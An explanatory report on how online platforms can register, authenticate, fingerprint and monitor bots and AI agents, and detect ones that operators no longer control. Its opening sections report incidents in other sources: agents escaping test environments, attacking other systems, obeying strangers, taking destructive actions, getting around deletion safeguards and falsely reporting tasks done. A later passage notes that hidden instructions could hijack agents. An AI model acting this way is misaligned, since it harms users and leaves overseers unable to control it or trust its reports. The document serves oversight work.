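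Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and Meta, where tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Meta's model then exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. Axios reported a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub.

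Developers often reduce safeguards in these tests, so the same models may behave better in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This finding is less reassuring for a forum than for ChatGPT users, because an operator like Maria runs her agent in different software and writes the instructions herself.

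### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira and colleagues, is closer to Maria's situation. In February 2026 the researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, and ran them around the clock. Four used Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, chat, file storage and unrestricted use of the machine's command line. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

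The resulting paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Impersonators fooled some of them, and unsafe behavior spread from one agent to another.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, a colleague's agent, to keep a made-up password secret. She then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting the whole email account. After she approved this twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

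Ash's owner could still have shut it down or cancelled its access, but he no longer had sole authority over it, because it also followed a stranger's instructions. This was a mild form of hijacking that required no stolen password. The owner also couldn't reliably know what Ash was doing, since several agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Some failures, such as the repeated email replies, lasted for days.

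The researchers wanted to show that these failures could happen, and they didn't try to estimate how often. They also gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow and ignored its advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. That advice is hard to follow for a forum bot like FernFinder, whose purpose is to answer strangers. But the agents showed little sign of getting out of control on their own. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

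### Incidents that users posted online

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases outside the laboratory by searching X for posts in which people shared their exchanges with AI systems. Its paper, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), analysed more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

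The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly disregarding an instruction. They counted only reports that scored at least five out of nine for the strength of their evidence, and merged reports of the same incident. In some cases, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

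The study is good evidence that such behaviour happens in ordinary use, but not of how common it is. Dividing 698 by 183,000 gives about 0.4%, but the researchers collected only posts that matched their search terms and included a screenshot or a link to a chat. People seldom post transcripts of an agent doing as it was told, so the true share of all exchanges could be much lower. The total number of incidents is surely higher than 698, since most users don't publish their problems on X. Screenshots are also easier to fake than links to a chat.

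The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growth in the number of people using agents might explain it, but the comparison doesn't account for that growth.

The study's selection method misses agents that nobody is watching, which is a problem for platforms worried about bots out of control. Every incident in the study reached X because someone was paying attention to the AI system, and an unattended agent would produce no screenshots, however badly it behaved. The study also defines an incident by what the AI system did, so an incident counts whether or not the user could stop it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected no catastrophic incidents.

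### Whether any loss of control has lasted

As of December 2026, none of the sources cited here documents a confirmed case of a bot on a public platform that stayed beyond everyone's control. The OpenAI and AISI episodes show that agents can do serious damage before anyone intervenes, but both lasted days, and in each the operator could shut down the machines once it knew what was happening.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the July cases, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. METR judged that surviving a determined shutdown attempt was well beyond the abilities the agents had shown. It also reported that no agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI have since weakened the finding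 about monitoring and logs, but the judgment about shutdown still fits the evidence.

METR's list isn't a random sample either. Eighteen incidents came from its own tests, two came anonymously from companies, and 21 of the remaining 24 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models. A developer that publishes more will therefore appear to have more incidents. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

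Public cases usually begin when somebody notices the bot, as happened with MJ Rathbun, the coding agent, and TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no bot has been doing conspicuous harm for months while everyone tried and failed to stop it. It is much weaker evidence that there are no orphaned bots. If FernFinder kept identifying ferns correctly for a year after Maria's death, nobody would have a reason to report it.

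## Registering bots and their operators in advance

Moderators can't tell whether a bot has strayed from its purpose unless they know that purpose. Suppose a forum account called FernFinder posts 200 messages about cheap fertiliser one night. If its owner, Maria, registered it as a bot that identifies ferns and posts at most 20 replies a day, the moderators can see that something has changed and ask her about it. If they have only an account name and an unverified email address, they have to guess, because the owner may have set the bot up to advertise fertiliser.

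Moderators can't tell from registration alone whether anyone still controls a bot. Maria may have started selling fertiliser and forgotten to update the form, and a bot that no one controls can keep to its registered purpose for years. But when a bot departs from that purpose, moderators can point to the change and ask the registered operator to explain it.

### What a platform can require

The English-language Wikipedia has long approved bots before they run. Under its bot policy, operators apply to the Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, and need approval for each task.

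A bot on Wikipedia must have its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot". This publicly labelled account keeps the bot's edits separate from its operator's, which makes a change in its behaviour easier to see. But approval can reduce scrutiny. Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from the default list of recent changes, so someone who hijacked an approved bot might go unnoticed for longer than someone who opened a new account.

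Operators must also state what the bot does, whether a person assists it, and when and how fast it runs. Using the bot for anything else breaks the rules, even if the edits are good. The statement is useful only if it is specific enough that a bot could violate it. The fertiliser posts would violate "replies only to identification questions and never links to shops", but not "helps gardeners".

Specific statements are easier to write for scripted bots than for AI agents. Wikipedia generally bars unsupervised bots from changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because operators can't foresee every mistake. That ban would cover much of what people use agents for. A forum that wants FernFinder has to accept a looser description and rely more on a list of things the bot will never do.

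The operator must be reachable too. Wikipedia requires a bot's page to identify its operator's account prominently, and anyone who runs a bot must answer questions promptly. Its policy also says operators shouldn't use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. This rule matters more for AI agents, because an agent that reads its owner's email could write a convincing reply to "Are you still in control of this?" A forum therefore needs a way to reach the operator that the agent can't use, such as a phone number.

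Contact details also go out of date. Wikipedia withdraws a bot's approval if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. That rule doesn't cover a bot that keeps running after its operator has left, because the bot's own edits count as activity. A forum could find such bots by asking operators to confirm every few months that they are still active.

Each bot should have its own password or key, so that the platform can tell which bot acted and cut it off without disabling the rest. A rate limit caps the damage. On Wikipedia, the customary maximum is 20 edits a minute unless a bot has explicit approval to go faster, and bots on trial must run slowly enough for people to review their edits. If the forum enforces Maria's limit of 20 replies a day, a thief who holds FernFinder's key for two days can post at most 40, even if Maria is dead and can't intervene.

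Finally, the operator and the platform each need a way to stop the bot, and they should test both. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests, but doesn't require, that a bot check a particular page before acting, so that other editors can switch it off there. The policy does usually require a short, monitored trial, after which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes, but this doesn't test whether anyone can stop the bot. The forum could add that test by asking Maria to pause FernFinder during the trial and checking that the next scheduled run doesn't start.

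Any Wikipedia administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight, without showing that its operator has lost control. The approval system depends on volunteers with time to read applications. A social network with millions of automated accounts would have to automate most of the process, which is one reason people are interested in credentials that software can check.

### How a bot signs its requests

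Websites have traditionally recognised visiting bots by the name a program gives itself or by its network address. Anyone can copy the name, and cloud companies share and reassign addresses among their customers. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, replaces both with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

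1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, gives the private key to the bot and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the bot uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the website's domain, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The bot sends the signature with the request, along with a description of what it covers and the address of the public key.
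4. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature matches.
5. If it does, the website can log, limit or block that key address, much as it now does with network addresses.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed those parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the bot, whether the bot is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If a thief copies FernFinder's private key, the thief's signatures will be valid too. Maria can remove the public key from her site, but other websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The protocol has no faster way to revoke a key.

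The signature also doesn't have to cover the text of a post. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A forum that wants proof that FernFinder's key signed the advice about fern spores would have to require signatures that cover the text.

Companies are already using the protocol, though the IETF hasn't finished it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, proposed it in May 2025 and checks signatures across its network, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter set a target of April 2026 for submitting the main specifications for approval, but the working group didn't adopt a draft until 1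 September, and that draft can still change.

A signature doesn't state the bot's purpose either. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a file in which a bot's operator publishes its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. This would be a machine-readable version of the statement on a Wikipedia bot's page, but no approvals group would question what the operator declares.

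### Tying an agent to a person

When ChatGPT's agent signs a request, the website learns that it came from OpenAI's service but not which customer sent it. The IETF group has excluded identifying that customer from its work. A platform that wants to reach the customer needs a credential that links the agent to them.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others may need. They proposed this partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

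*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the link could work, building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links them and records what the user has allowed the agent to do. Maria's delegation token could allow FernFinder to answer identification questions on one forum until the end of June, and the forum's software could check all three tokens before accepting a post.

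The expiry date may be the most useful part for a platform worried about control. If Maria has to renew the delegation every three months, an orphaned FernFinder loses its access even if nobody notices that she has died. This works only if the agent can't renew the token itself, so it must not have access to the login Maria uses for renewals. Even a current token shows only that she authorised the agent when she signed it, and she could have lost the server's password the next day.

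The US standards agency, NIST, is working on the same problem through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency asks which identity standards exist for agents and how they might need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would adapt existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, and examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who gave the agent its authority. The concept paper only proposes a project and does not give platforms a standard to apply.

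Cloudflare offers a more limited way to link an agent to the account behind it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now use a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one account on a shared agent service. A website can use the code to block one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the service. Cloudflare also announced a coalition in November 2026 to develop delegation standards further, but hasn't named the members. Cloudflare's proposals mainly concern agents that companies host for their users, and it treats software such as OpenClaw separately, so the proposals may not help with FernFinder.

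### Proof that a model is involved

Registering an account as an AI agent doesn't prove that a language model is running it, because a simple script can use the same credentials. In October 2026, Xu and Li proposed "Proof-of-Agentness", a kind of reverse CAPTCHA that admits clients using a language model and keeps out simple scripts. They reason that a script can send junk with almost no computing resources, while an agent has to use them for each decision.

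In one version, the service sets a reading test. It fills a story template with randomly chosen names and facts, then asks a question whose answer it can calculate from those facts. The client receives only the question and the story, which is about 800 words long. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. Xu and Li wrote both scripts themselves, so a determined attacker might do better.

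The other version classifies a client by its behaviour on a website. The researchers recorded 720 visits to a test shop by people, scripts and agents, and trained four statistical classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. They correctly classified all 24 human visits in the test, but those visits came from only four people. All the errors were between scripts and agents, which the method is meant to distinguish. The two weakest classifiers each misclassified about 13% of script visits as agent visits.

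An attacker can also pay for a model to pass one test, then use a script for everything else. Xu and Li acknowledge this and suggest that services weigh how often they test against the burden on honest agents. Even a perfect test would show only that a model took part, so a hijacked agent would pass as easily as one whose owner was watching it.

### How registration failed at Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, did little checking when it registered bots. Wiz reported 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The number of registrations was therefore a poor measure of how many people were involved or how many agents were actually running.

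The open database also let outsiders post as any agent on the site, so even a carefully registered agent's posts could have come from a stranger. Moltbook secured the database and reset the agents' keys, which would have locked out anyone using a stolen key, but that couldn't establish who had written the earlier posts.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, reported that critics still thought people had written many of the posts. Under Meta, the site's terms make users responsible for what their agents do. This rule helps a moderator only if the site can find the user, so a verified link between agent and owner becomes more important.

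### Bots that never register, and the cost to those that do

Registration works best for operators who already intend to follow the rules. Meunier and Major write that their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and that nothing stops a bot from abandoning one identity and creating another. They also warn against treating unsigned requests as suspicious, since most web requests are unsigned.

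A platform can make registration a condition of running a bot. Moderators could then remove an unregistered bot for breaking that rule, as Wikipedia's administrators do, without investigating who controls it. They would first have to recognise it as a bot, and they could also remove harmless bots whose operators had carelessly failed to register them.

Identification can also harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that identification would let websites block particular bots that act in the public interest. A government site could block a bot that tracks police activity, and a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination. For an individual like Maria, a key can amount to a personal identifier that websites could use to track her. In August 2026 Meunier and Major prohibited tying keys to a specific person,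 but in their September draft they only warn of the privacy risk.

Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials instead. An independent organisation endorses bots that meet its conditions, such as belonging to a registered company. A bot can then prove to a website that it is endorsed without revealing which bot it is. The website can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to block a particular bot or link one visit to the next. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes PACT, a related project to verify legitimate web traffic without tracking users.

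Anonymous credentials suit bots that only read pages but are a poor fit for bots that post, because a moderator who suspects a loss of control needs to follow one bot over time and reach its operator. Operators can be reachable without making their legal names public. Wikipedia asks for the operator's account rather than their real identity, and it doesn't accept email as a substitute for contact on the site, partly because email can compromise anonymity. The forum could likewise show members that FernFinder is a bot with a verified operator and keep Maria's phone number private. Moltbook failed to protect its agents' keys adequately, so the forum would need stronger security for that number.

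## Telling an AI agent from a person or a scripted bot

When an account isn't registered as a bot, moderators have to work out who or what is running it before they can ask whether anyone controls it. Suppose a new forum member called MossyKate posts forty good answers about moss in a week. The account could be run by an enthusiast, a script that matches keywords to stored answers, or an AI agent.

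Software leaves traces that a website can measure. Researchers call a set of traces that identifies a particular program its fingerprint. An account that uses a web browser leaves many more traces than one that connects directly to the site's programming interface.

### Network and browser signals

A website first sees the visitor's network address, which can show whether the connection comes from a data centre or a home. To open an encrypted connection, the visitor's software then sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The list varies between programs, so it helps identify the one connecting. Each request for a page also carries headers, short lines in which the browser describes itself. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read further details from the browser, such as its screen size and permission settings.

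Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much these signals reveal. They set up test websites with various anti-bot defences, browsed the sites themselves, and sent 12 tools to them: three simple downloaders, three programs for scripting a browser, and six AI agents, including OpenClaw. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to identify each visitor as a person or a particular tool. A classifier using all the signals was right 99.3% of the time.

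Agents that run on a company's servers were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT's agent reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. An agent on the user's own machine shares that person's network address and often sends the same list of supported encryption methods as their browser, so the classifiers had to rely on finer browser details. Some agents offer a "stealth" mode, but this often made them easier to spot because the altered settings were inconsistent with each other.

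A website can recognise an agent and still fail to keep it out. OpenClaw got past every defence in the study, including a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to admit only people). Claude for Chrome, an agent that runs inside the user's browser, did so with one of its two models. MossyKate passing a CAPTCHA is therefore now weak evidence that a person is present.

### Timing and actions on the page

Agents also differ from people, and from one another, in how they use a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, 30 volunteers and three conventional web crawlers on a specially built site, with each agent and crawler making 30 visits. The site's seven pages were deliberately awkward to use. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked it. Some agents typed an email address one key at a time, while Skyvern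 filled in the box without pressing a key. ChatGPT's agent worked in quick bursts separated by long pauses.

The table shows how often a classifier correctly identified the visitor from each kind of signal. The first column of results comes from Fayolle's test sites and the second from Kang's. The two experiments used different tools, so a difference between the columns doesn't show that one method is better.

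| Signals used | Sites with anti-bot defences | Seven-page site |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| Encrypted-connection settings | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Request headers | Not tested alone | 82.0% |
| Browser details, including headers | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Actions on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| All combined | 99.3% | 100% |

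The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical network signals. The classifier never identified Google's agent correctly from connection settings or headers alone. Mouse movements and typing each separated all three agents perfectly, but those scores exclude the crawlers, which don't click or type.

The volunteers' network signals are less informative than they look. To protect the volunteers' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the research team's laptop, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop rather than a person. When the researchers removed signals that might identify the machine, connection settings became a poorer guide to which visitors were people, but actions on the page still identified everyone.

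### The limits of human-or-bot classification

Many bot detectors classify every visitor as either human or bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers on data from people and scripted bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the classifiers labeled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of these sessions as human.

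The fourth caught every agent, but it relied on incidental features. For instance, the agents' sessions lacked scroll-wheel signals, and the classifier had learned to treat such gaps as a sign of a bot. The researchers consider this brittle, since an agent that scrolled differently might get through. Even when the classifier is right, a forum that permits AI agents but bans spam scripts can't use the label "bot" to tell them apart.

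The researchers then added "agent" as a third category and retrained the classifiers with examples. They then caught every agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. The classifiers still caught every agent without any measure of the pauses while a model works out its next step, though Choudhary and colleagues had expected those pauses to reveal agents. Two other measures were enough: how often mouse movement was reported, and how much the length of a click varied. Both reflect Playwright, the browser-automation program that carried out Claude's clicks. The researchers expect this detector to miss agents that control a computer in other ways.

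A scripted bot can also use Playwright, without a language model, and might then look much like an agent. The study can't show whether its classifiers would tell the two apart, because the researchers generated the scripted bots' measurements from statistical distributions instead of recording real bots. The evidence for telling agents from people is stronger, since both sets of sessions were real. Fayolle's experiment included real browser scripts and could recognise them, mainly because the default settings of automation programs reveal that they are in use.

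### Agents missing from the training data

The human-or-bot classifiers failed on a kind of visitor they had not been trained on, and the newer classifiers may fail in the same way when a new agent appears. Fayolle and Kang both tested their classifiers on new visits from tools used in training, and neither tested on an agent left out of the training data. Fayolle and colleagues also saw several tools change during their four months of work.

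Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested unfamiliar settings directly in *Known By Their Actions*, though on a narrower question. They assumed that a website already knew its visitor was an agent and tried to identify the language model behind that agent. Fourteen models carried out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, keypresses and timing.

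The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or names the wrong model. The average was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Timing was the most useful clue. This is compatible with Choudhary's finding that pauses were unnecessary, because Lugoloobi's team ran every model through the same automation software, so the remaining differences came largely from the models.

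The scores fell sharply when the setting changed:

- **A different agent framework.** In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one framework scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on another, which is about as good as guessing.
- **A different website.** Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored between 0.26 and 0.30.
- **An unfamiliar model.** The classifiers could usually detect that a model was new to them at a rate somewhat better than chance. They did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks with Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to name when it was in the training data.

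Training on examples from both frameworks restored most of the accuracy. A forum would therefore need to keep collecting examples of agents using its own pages. Registered bots could supply some if their operators declare which software they use. The method also needs many actions per visit. The average score was only 0.27 after ten recorded actions and reached 0.72 after about a hundred, so an agent that logs in, posts one reply and leaves may not do enough for the method to work.

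### Text and posting patterns

A social network can also use an account's profile and posting history as evidence. *TRACE-Bot*, a system by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), uses both to distinguish accounts run by language models from accounts run by people. It examines profile details such as the biography, follower count and creation date. It also writes the account's history as a string of letters, with one letter each for an original post, a repost and a reply, and measures how much the string can be compressed, because a repetitive history compresses more. Finally, two AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each post.

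The system was right 98.46% of the time on a set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 people from Twitter, and 97.50% of the time on a second set of 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 people. Profile details alone scored 98.46% on the first set and 99.00% on the second, so adding the posts did not improve overall accuracy. Accuracy with the text scores alone was 82.2% on the first set and 79.5% on the second. With only the order of posts, reposts and replies, it was 88.2% on the first set but only 55.0% on the second.

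These results may not carry over to a forum today. The people in the Twitter set came from research collections dating from about 2017 to 2019, while the bots were newer, so the classifier could have succeeded partly by telling old accounts from new ones. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on accounts from the same sets, and they acknowledge that they haven't properly tested scripted bots, other platforms or other languages. Also, an operator writes a profile once, so MossyKate's biography could be entirely Kate's own work even if an agent has written every post since.

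### People who draft with AI, and people wrongly flagged

The reverse is just as possible. Kate might choose the questions, write her answers, ask a chatbot to tidy the prose and paste the result into the forum. A text detector could then correctly identify the words as a language model's, even though browser signals correctly show a person at the keyboard. Kate may have broken a rule about AI-written posts, but she isn't a bot, and she can stop whenever she likes.

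The five studies provide little evidence about people like her. Four of them didn't examine writing, and the human posts in TRACE-Bot's Twitter dataset date from before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues call AI-text detectors imperfect and treat their scores only as supporting evidence. A moderator should be at least as cautious, since a detector can correctly give a high score to AI-written text posted by a person.

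Some accounts are used by both a person and an agent. Claude for Chrome can use the accounts its user is already logged in to, so the user could post in the morning and hand over to the agent in the afternoon. The four browser studies classify visits, and a label that is correct for one visit may be wrong for the account's next one.

Even a small error rate can affect many people. Choudhary's three-category classifiers mislabelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions, all of them as scripted bots. Suppose a forum has 10,000 human members and 100 bots, and its detector catches every bot but wrongly flags 1% of the people. Half the 200 accounts it flags will be human. If the forum repeats the check at every visit, it will eventually flag more members by mistake.

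A detector's catch rate is meaningless without its false alarm rate, the share of people it flags as bots. In Wang's comparison, an older system called BotRuler caught 99.9% of the bots, but its overall accuracy was 54% on one set and 50% on the other because it labelled nearly everyone a bot.

Some people are probably more likely than others to be mistaken for an AI agent. A person who navigates by keyboard makes few mouse movements, a trait that helped to identify Claude's sessions. Choudhary's human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, Fayolle's from the researchers' own Linux machines and Kang's from volunteers on a borrowed laptop. A forum can't learn from this data how often it would flag members who use a phone, a screen reader or only a keyboard.

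### Why the software's name doesn't settle who controls it

Even if the forum avoids all these errors and correctly identifies FernFinder as an OpenClaw agent running a particular model, it still doesn't know whether Maria can stop the agent. The same software on the same server leaves the same fingerprint whether Maria, a thief or nobody is in charge. If a thief moved the account to another machine, the fingerprint might change, but the forum would notice only if it compared the new fingerprint with the account's earlier ones.

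Detecting a person doesn't show that the operator is still in control either, because the person typing could be the thief. Identifying the type of bot doesn't help with this, since a simple script can keep running after its operator is gone as easily as an AI agent can.

If a forum can identify the model behind an agent, and only one company offers that model, the forum can still work out which company to ask for records. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could also identify a visiting agent's model, choose hidden instructions known to work against it, and so take some control of the agent away from its operator.

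## Building a baseline of a bot's normal behaviour

FernFinder's software doesn't reveal who controls it, but the forum has months of the account's posts. If the account's behaviour changes, the forum can work out when the change began and ask Maria about it. To do this, the forum needs a baseline, a statistical description of how an account or others like it normally behave.

A baseline can help platforms detect a hijacked bot, because the hijacker usually wants to use the account for something new. It helps little with an orphaned bot that keeps behaving as before.

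### What to measure

The forum could describe FernFinder by six features.

| Feature | FernFinder's usual behaviour | A departure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | About 6 posts a day | 12 posts a day for a week |
| Timing | Gaps of 4 hours on average, day and night | Bursts of posts seconds apart |
| Topics | Ferns and the occasional moss | Fertiliser prices |
| Targets | Members who have asked a question | Members who have asked nothing |
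| Tools | Public replies | Private messages |
| Tone | Brief and polite | Urgent sales talk |

The forum can get the rate, timing and targets of a bot's activity from its own database. Measuring topics and tone requires software that classifies text, and that software makes mistakes. The forum can also see only the bot's use of the site's own tools, such as private messages.

The forum should track several features, because a change may affect only one. If a thief posts six fertiliser advertisements a day on FernFinder's usual schedule, the bot's topics change while its rate and timing stay the same. But each added feature makes a healthy bot more likely to look unusual, so the forum shouldn't track features it would never act on.

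### What to compare it with

Comparing a bot with similar bots helps to separate a change in that bot from a change in its surroundings. If FernFinder's posts double in May, that is a clear departure from the account's own past, but if every plant-identification bot on the forum is also twice as busy, the likely cause is spring. The comparison can also make a harmless bot look suspicious just because it is unusual.

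Comparing a bot with its own past behaviour or with other bots on the forum would not catch one that has advertised fertiliser since its first day, if the forum is full of similar bots. To catch it, the forum has to compare the bot's behaviour with its declared purpose, if the operator registered one.

The forum must also choose a window, the period the baseline describes. A single week can't show how much FernFinder's behaviour normally varies from week to week, and a year may include months when the bot ran on different instructions. Several weeks is a reasonable start for a bot that posts daily. The window should end before the period the forum wants to test, or the baseline will include the suspicious posts.

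### A measure of regular timing

Researchers often summarise an account's timing with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average, and dividing it by the mean lets researchers compare a bot that posts hourly with one that posts weekly.

Take two series of gaps, in hours:

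- 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 3.8
- 0.5, 9, 1, 0.2, 12, 1.3

Both sets of gaps between posts add up to 24 hours and have a mean of 4 hours. The first has a standard deviation of about 0.13 hours and a coefficient of variation of about 0.03, compared with about 4.7 hours and 1.17 for the second. The average rate is six posts a day in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

### The Moltbook timing study

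In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used the coefficient to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that people prompted. The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks and included 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents. Moltbook told agents to check the site every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals and that a person's prompts would break the rhythm.

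Li scored only accounts with at least five posts, which left 9,838, or 17.6% of the total. Li excluded comments because agents often write them in reaction to something. Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those with one above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly regular account.

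Li had no list of agents known to be under human direction, so the classes were mainly checked against which accounts returned first after a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after a security breach for what Li describes as 44 hours, and operators had to reconnect their agents when it returned. In the first six hours after that, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that the human-influenced agents had come back first, as one would expect if people were running them.

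This check is much weaker than it looks, because every operator had to act before an agent could return, whether the agent ran on a timer or waited for prompts. An early return shows that an operator was paying attention, but an attentive operator may still leave all the posting to the agent. Li also contradicts this account elsewhere in the paper, saying that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and resumed before people did.

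The dates of the outage are also a problem. Li puts it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Other records show activity during that time, so the site can't have been down for the whole period, though it may have been down for part of it. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analyses an archive of Moltbook in which comments run continuously for 63.5 hours from 04:20 on 2 February, and 33 of those hours fall inside Li's outage. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes agents' posts from 1 and 2 February. Three of the datasets that *MoltNet* (2026) combines cover every day from 1 to 3 February.

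The outage may even have created some of the irregularity it was supposed to explain. Suppose a bot has 20 gaps of exactly 4 hours between posts and one of 44 hours while the site is down. Its coefficient would be 1.44, so it would be classed as human-influenced even though it posts on a fixed timer. Li removed gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. Every account that posted before the shutdown and returned soon after would have had such a gap, which could account for part of the 87.7%.

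Other evidence in the study didn't support the timing classes either. Promotional language and signs that a post completed an assigned task were about as common among regular accounts as among irregular ones, and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts didn't match the classes. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different things. That may be right, but the classes still lack independent support. Li acknowledges the lack of known cases and adds that the work took less than three weeks under extreme time pressure and may contain errors.

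### Why a bot can be irregular without human help

An agent that wakes on a regular timer may not post every time. Suppose FernFinder checks the forum every 30 minutes and has a one-in-eight chance of posting each time, for an average of six posts a day. The coefficient for a bot like this is the square root of 1 − p, where p is the chance of posting at each check. For FernFinder, that is about 0.94, almost twice Li's limit for an autonomous agent. If questions about ferns tend to arrive in clusters, the coefficient could easily pass 1.0 without Maria intervening.

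Lewis accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove human authorship. An agent may run ahead of schedule because another account mentioned it, or retry after the site rejected a request. It may also stop because the laptop it runs on shuts down or its owner runs out of credit with the model provider.

A change in instructions has a similar effect. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site changed its check-in interval from 4 hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that obeyed both versions exactly might have had ten gaps of 4 hours followed by forty of 30 minutes. Its coefficient would be about 1.17, the same as that of the irregular series above.

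The site's busiest accounts are the clearest counterexample. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the timing of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of the 40-day study. They classed 99 as irregular, yet the typical gap between one agent's actions was under four minutes, and about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second, which is too short for a person to type a message. The agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient. The study isn't an exact test of Li's method, because it counted comments as well as posts and set the limit for irregularity at 0.7.

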